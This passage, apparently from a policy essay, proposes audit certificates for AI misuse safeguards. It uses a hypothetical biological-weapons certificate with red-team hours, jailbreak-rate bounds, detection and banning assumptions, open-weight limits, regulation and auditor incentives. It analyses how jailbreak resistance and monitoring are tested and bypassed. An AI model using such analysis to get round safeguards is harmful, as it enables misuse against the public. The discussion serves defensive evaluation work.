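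### A hypothetical certificate

The entries below are invented, but an auditor could fill in each of them with existing methods.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model M 3.2 with filter release 14, through the developer's own interface, web browsing on, customer fine-tuning off |
| Domain | Help with biological weapons only |
| Attacker | One person, skilled with language models but not trained in biology, with three months and $30,000 |
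| Effort | Six experts for 50 hours each, with full descriptions of the filters and accounts exempt from bans |
| Result | No universal jailbreak at a 75% threshold; 11 of 200 requests answered at least once |
| Confidence (95%) | An expert's average search takes over 100 hours; the same effort would get answers to less than about 9% of similar requests |
| Capability if safeguards fail | The same as the version without refusals, with that version's test results attached |
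| Conditions | Filters, identity checks, bans and traffic-level monitoring stay on; logs kept for 30 days; every confirmed jailbreak fixed or access restricted within seven days |
| Expiry | Six months after testing |
| Retest | New weights, new tools, customer fine-tuning, weaker monitoring, or a relevant new attack |

The first confidence figure is 300 hours divided by three. The second is the highest rate at which the model would still have a 5% chance of answering 11 or fewer of 200 requests, and it applies only if the auditor picked the 200 at random from a larger collection. Neither figure accounts for attacks that take a long time to develop. If the easiest jailbreak takes anyone at least 60 hours, six people who each stop after 50 hours will not find it, even though they spend 300 hours in total. The certificate should therefore state the hours per person as well as the total.

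One successful search doesn't necessarily invalidate the certificate. If the experts had found a universal jailbreak once in their 300 hours, the lower bound on the average search time would be about 63 hours instead of 100. The developer would, however, have to fix the weakness and have it retested before release.

The figures don't show that the system withstands the attacker in the third row, who works full-time for three months, or about 500 hours. If the average search takes 100 hours, an attacker with an expert's skill will find a jailbreak within 500 hours 99% of the time. The auditor could say that at most one in ten such attackers would succeed only if the average search took about 4,700 hours or more. To show that, testers would have to work more than 14,000 hours without finding a jailbreak, which would cost about $2.8 million at $200 an hour.

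Detection can make up much of the difference. Suppose an attacker needs 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the service detects and permanently excludes the attacker after 25 hours on average. The attacker then finds a jailbreak before being excluded in 25 / (25 + 100), or 20%, of cases. If the monitoring stops, the figure goes back to 99%. The conditions in the certificate are therefore as important as the test results. The auditor also has to test detection, using people who try to avoid it. Permanent exclusion is a demanding assumption, because if the attacker can return under another name in two days, exclusion only delays the search.

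For the capability entry, an auditor should assume that a jailbroken model is as capable as one without refusals. Clymer and colleagues assume the same when they simulate a sudden jailbreak, and Zhu and colleagues measured only a small loss of accuracy in jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6, which supports the assumption. Auditors need unusual access to measure this capability. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the ability to switch safeguards off, access to fine-tuning, and regular discussions with the developer's technical staff.

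The system entry has to name the service as well as the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that customers who buy access through a reseller can't verify which model they are getting. The reseller may have substituted another model or left out a filter, and a certificate for the developer's own service wouldn't cover either case. Customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections that Zhou and colleagues reviewed for this problem on their own.

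A certificate for an exact version would also expire almost at once. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its model and filters every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks, and an auditor can't spend 300 hours on each update. A practical solution is to certify the update procedure along with the system. After every routine update, the developer reruns a fixed set of old attacks and harmless requests and logs the results, and the auditor inspects a sample of the logs. A fixed set is a weak test of security but a reasonable check that a repair hasn't broken something else.

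Larger changes need new red teaming. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions a developer opening a fine-tuning service, outsiders discovering new ways around safeguards, and new agent software, which can draw abilities out of an old model without changing it. The auditor should agree in advance on what counts as a relevant change. For example, the certificate could lapse when anyone shows the auditor a universal jailbreak that takes the named attacker less than 20 hours to find or copy.

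The expiry date accounts for changes that nobody reports. A jailbreak may circulate privately for months, and a developer has little reason to announce that its filters have become less effective. The six-month limit is a judgement, but the difference AISI measured between two systems released six months apart suggests that a much older result would describe a different generation of attacks and defences.

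### Certificates for open-weight models

Developers can't meet most of the conditions in that certificate for a model that people can download, because they can't monitor what users ask, close accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's refusals with very little effort. In the uplift model, E(r) is then close to zero, and the protected model is no safer than the unprotected one.

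Red-team hours are the wrong measure for an open-weight model. Even if an auditor spent 300 hours failing to jailbreak it, an attacker would remove the refusals by modifying the weights. The certificate has to rest on what the model can't do after modification. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) bases an argument of this kind on capability evaluations, and distinguishes it from arguments that rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour.

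The auditor still has to specify an attacker, but this attacker's effort goes into strengthening the model. The certificate might state that specialists with $1 million of computing removed the model's refusals, gave it a browser and laboratory software, and trained it on biology, and that it still did no better on the stated tests than publicly available tools. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss came close to this. If the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, the certificate should also state how much fine-tuning the specialists needed to restore the missing knowledge, because an attacker would have to restore it too.

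An expiry date is less effective for an open-weight model than for a hosted service. When a hosted service's certificate lapses, the developer can withdraw the service, but copies of an open-weight model remain in use, and attackers can apply newer training methods to them. A model that falls just short of a dangerous capability at release may reach it within months, even if its developer does nothing. The auditor should therefore require the model to be below that capability by a set margin at release.

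Supporters of open models can also argue that a release may help defenders more than attackers. The AI Security Institute gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and Clymer and colleagues point out that such measures would appear in their model as less damage per attack or a lower chance of success. This benefit may be a good reason to release a model, but it is a poor basis for a certificate because it depends on what thousands of other organisations do with the model, which the auditor can't test.

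A company that hosts an open-weight model behind its own filters can get an ordinary certificate for its service, but buyers should not read it as a certificate for the weights.

### What current rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the contents of such a certificate. Developers that sign it agree to elicit their models' capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers realistically could, and to make their safeguards robust to pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. They also agree to independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with mandatory duties in the EU's AI Act. The detailed results go mainly to the EU's AI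 Office, so a customer may never learn how many hours the evaluators worked.

American rules rely more on disclosure by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, centres on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. A developer can describe its testing in such a framework without an outsider repeating the tests. A White House accord with leading developers involves outside auditors but is voluntary.

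Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, concern the certifiers. SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and would give a certified developer some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state.

The wording of a certificate would matter much more if certification gave developers legal protection. Suppose an auditor certified that a model could resist a lone individual, and a funded team then used it to cause harm. If the certificate stated only that the model "meets the safety standard", a court would have to work out whether the developer had claimed it could resist such a team. A certificate that specified the type of attacker and the amount of effort would settle that question and stop the developer from claiming protection for attacks it never tested.

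### Objections

Buyers may take "certified" to mean "safe". Some will do so whatever the certificate contains, as some buyers of safes presumably do. A rating that includes its own limit makes this mistake less likely, so "biological misuse, 100 expert hours" is a better label than a green tick or a grade of A. The auditor can also list the residual vulnerabilities on the first page. Extreme caution has drawbacks too. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that exaggerate risk can burden companies needlessly and lead people to ignore the evaluations.

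Developers will also train their systems to pass the audit. If the auditor always uses the same attacks, a developer can block those and leave similar ones working, so FAR.AI's fixed list is only a minimum standard. In the safety case, the safeguard team never sees the test requests, and the developer doesn't train on the red team's prompts except through the same patching it uses for everyone. The auditor can also add new people and techniques each time. Some training to the test is welcome, because the certificate is meant to encourage developers to build better filters against inventive attackers.

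The conflict of interest is harder to remove. A developer pays for the audit and wants a clean result, and an auditor who finds too much may not be hired again. Red-teamers have similar incentives. Clymer and colleagues propose paying them a bonus for successful attacks, replacing those who do much worse than their peers, and hiring nobody who owns shares in the developer. These measures address the incentives of individual testers, but not those of the firm that employs them.

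A developer could also hire several auditors and publish only the best result. If each of five audits has an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is a 97% chance that at least one will find none. To prevent this, developers could register every audit with a public body before it begins, and the certificate could list all of them, including any the developer cancelled.

The same body could check the auditors' work. Under the Common Criteria, each national scheme has a way to check that its evaluators are competent, for instance by having them present their findings or by repeating part of the evaluation. That body could also choose the auditor, with the developer paying into a common fund. But few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for the leading developers or hope to.

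Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes outside assessors who test a developer's conclusions with different methods from those who supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The second group does useful work but is closer to the developer's own team, so a certificate shouldn't list its hours as independent.

At the same $200 an hour, the 300 hours in the hypothetical certificate would cost $60,000 before the capability tests, a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a company of five people. European evaluators of ordinary IT products already have a way to limit such costs. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) sets the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task, so a developer knows the size of the evaluation in advance. An evaluation on a fixed budget supports a weaker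 claim, and the certificate can show how much weaker by giving the hours.

Many small developers wouldn't need to pay for red-teaming of their safeguards, because a cheaper capability evaluation is enough when a model clearly lacks a dangerous capability. A company that builds on a large developer's model could rely on the original certificate as long as it left the filters and monitoring in place. Only companies that offer dangerous capabilities to the public would have to pay for the full test, and they should treat it as a cost of offering those capabilities.

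The last objection is that attackers will move to other systems, as Timm and colleagues expect. A certificate can't prevent this, but it can show governments and customers which systems are easy to jailbreak. They can't learn this from a developer's assurance that its safeguards are strong.

Like the severity scales, the uplift model uses a baseline that changes over time, so a careless competitor's release would lower the certified system's uplift. The auditor should set the pass mark by the effort needed to break the system and report the uplift separately. Otherwise a developer could keep its certificate by waiting for a competitor to release a less safe system.
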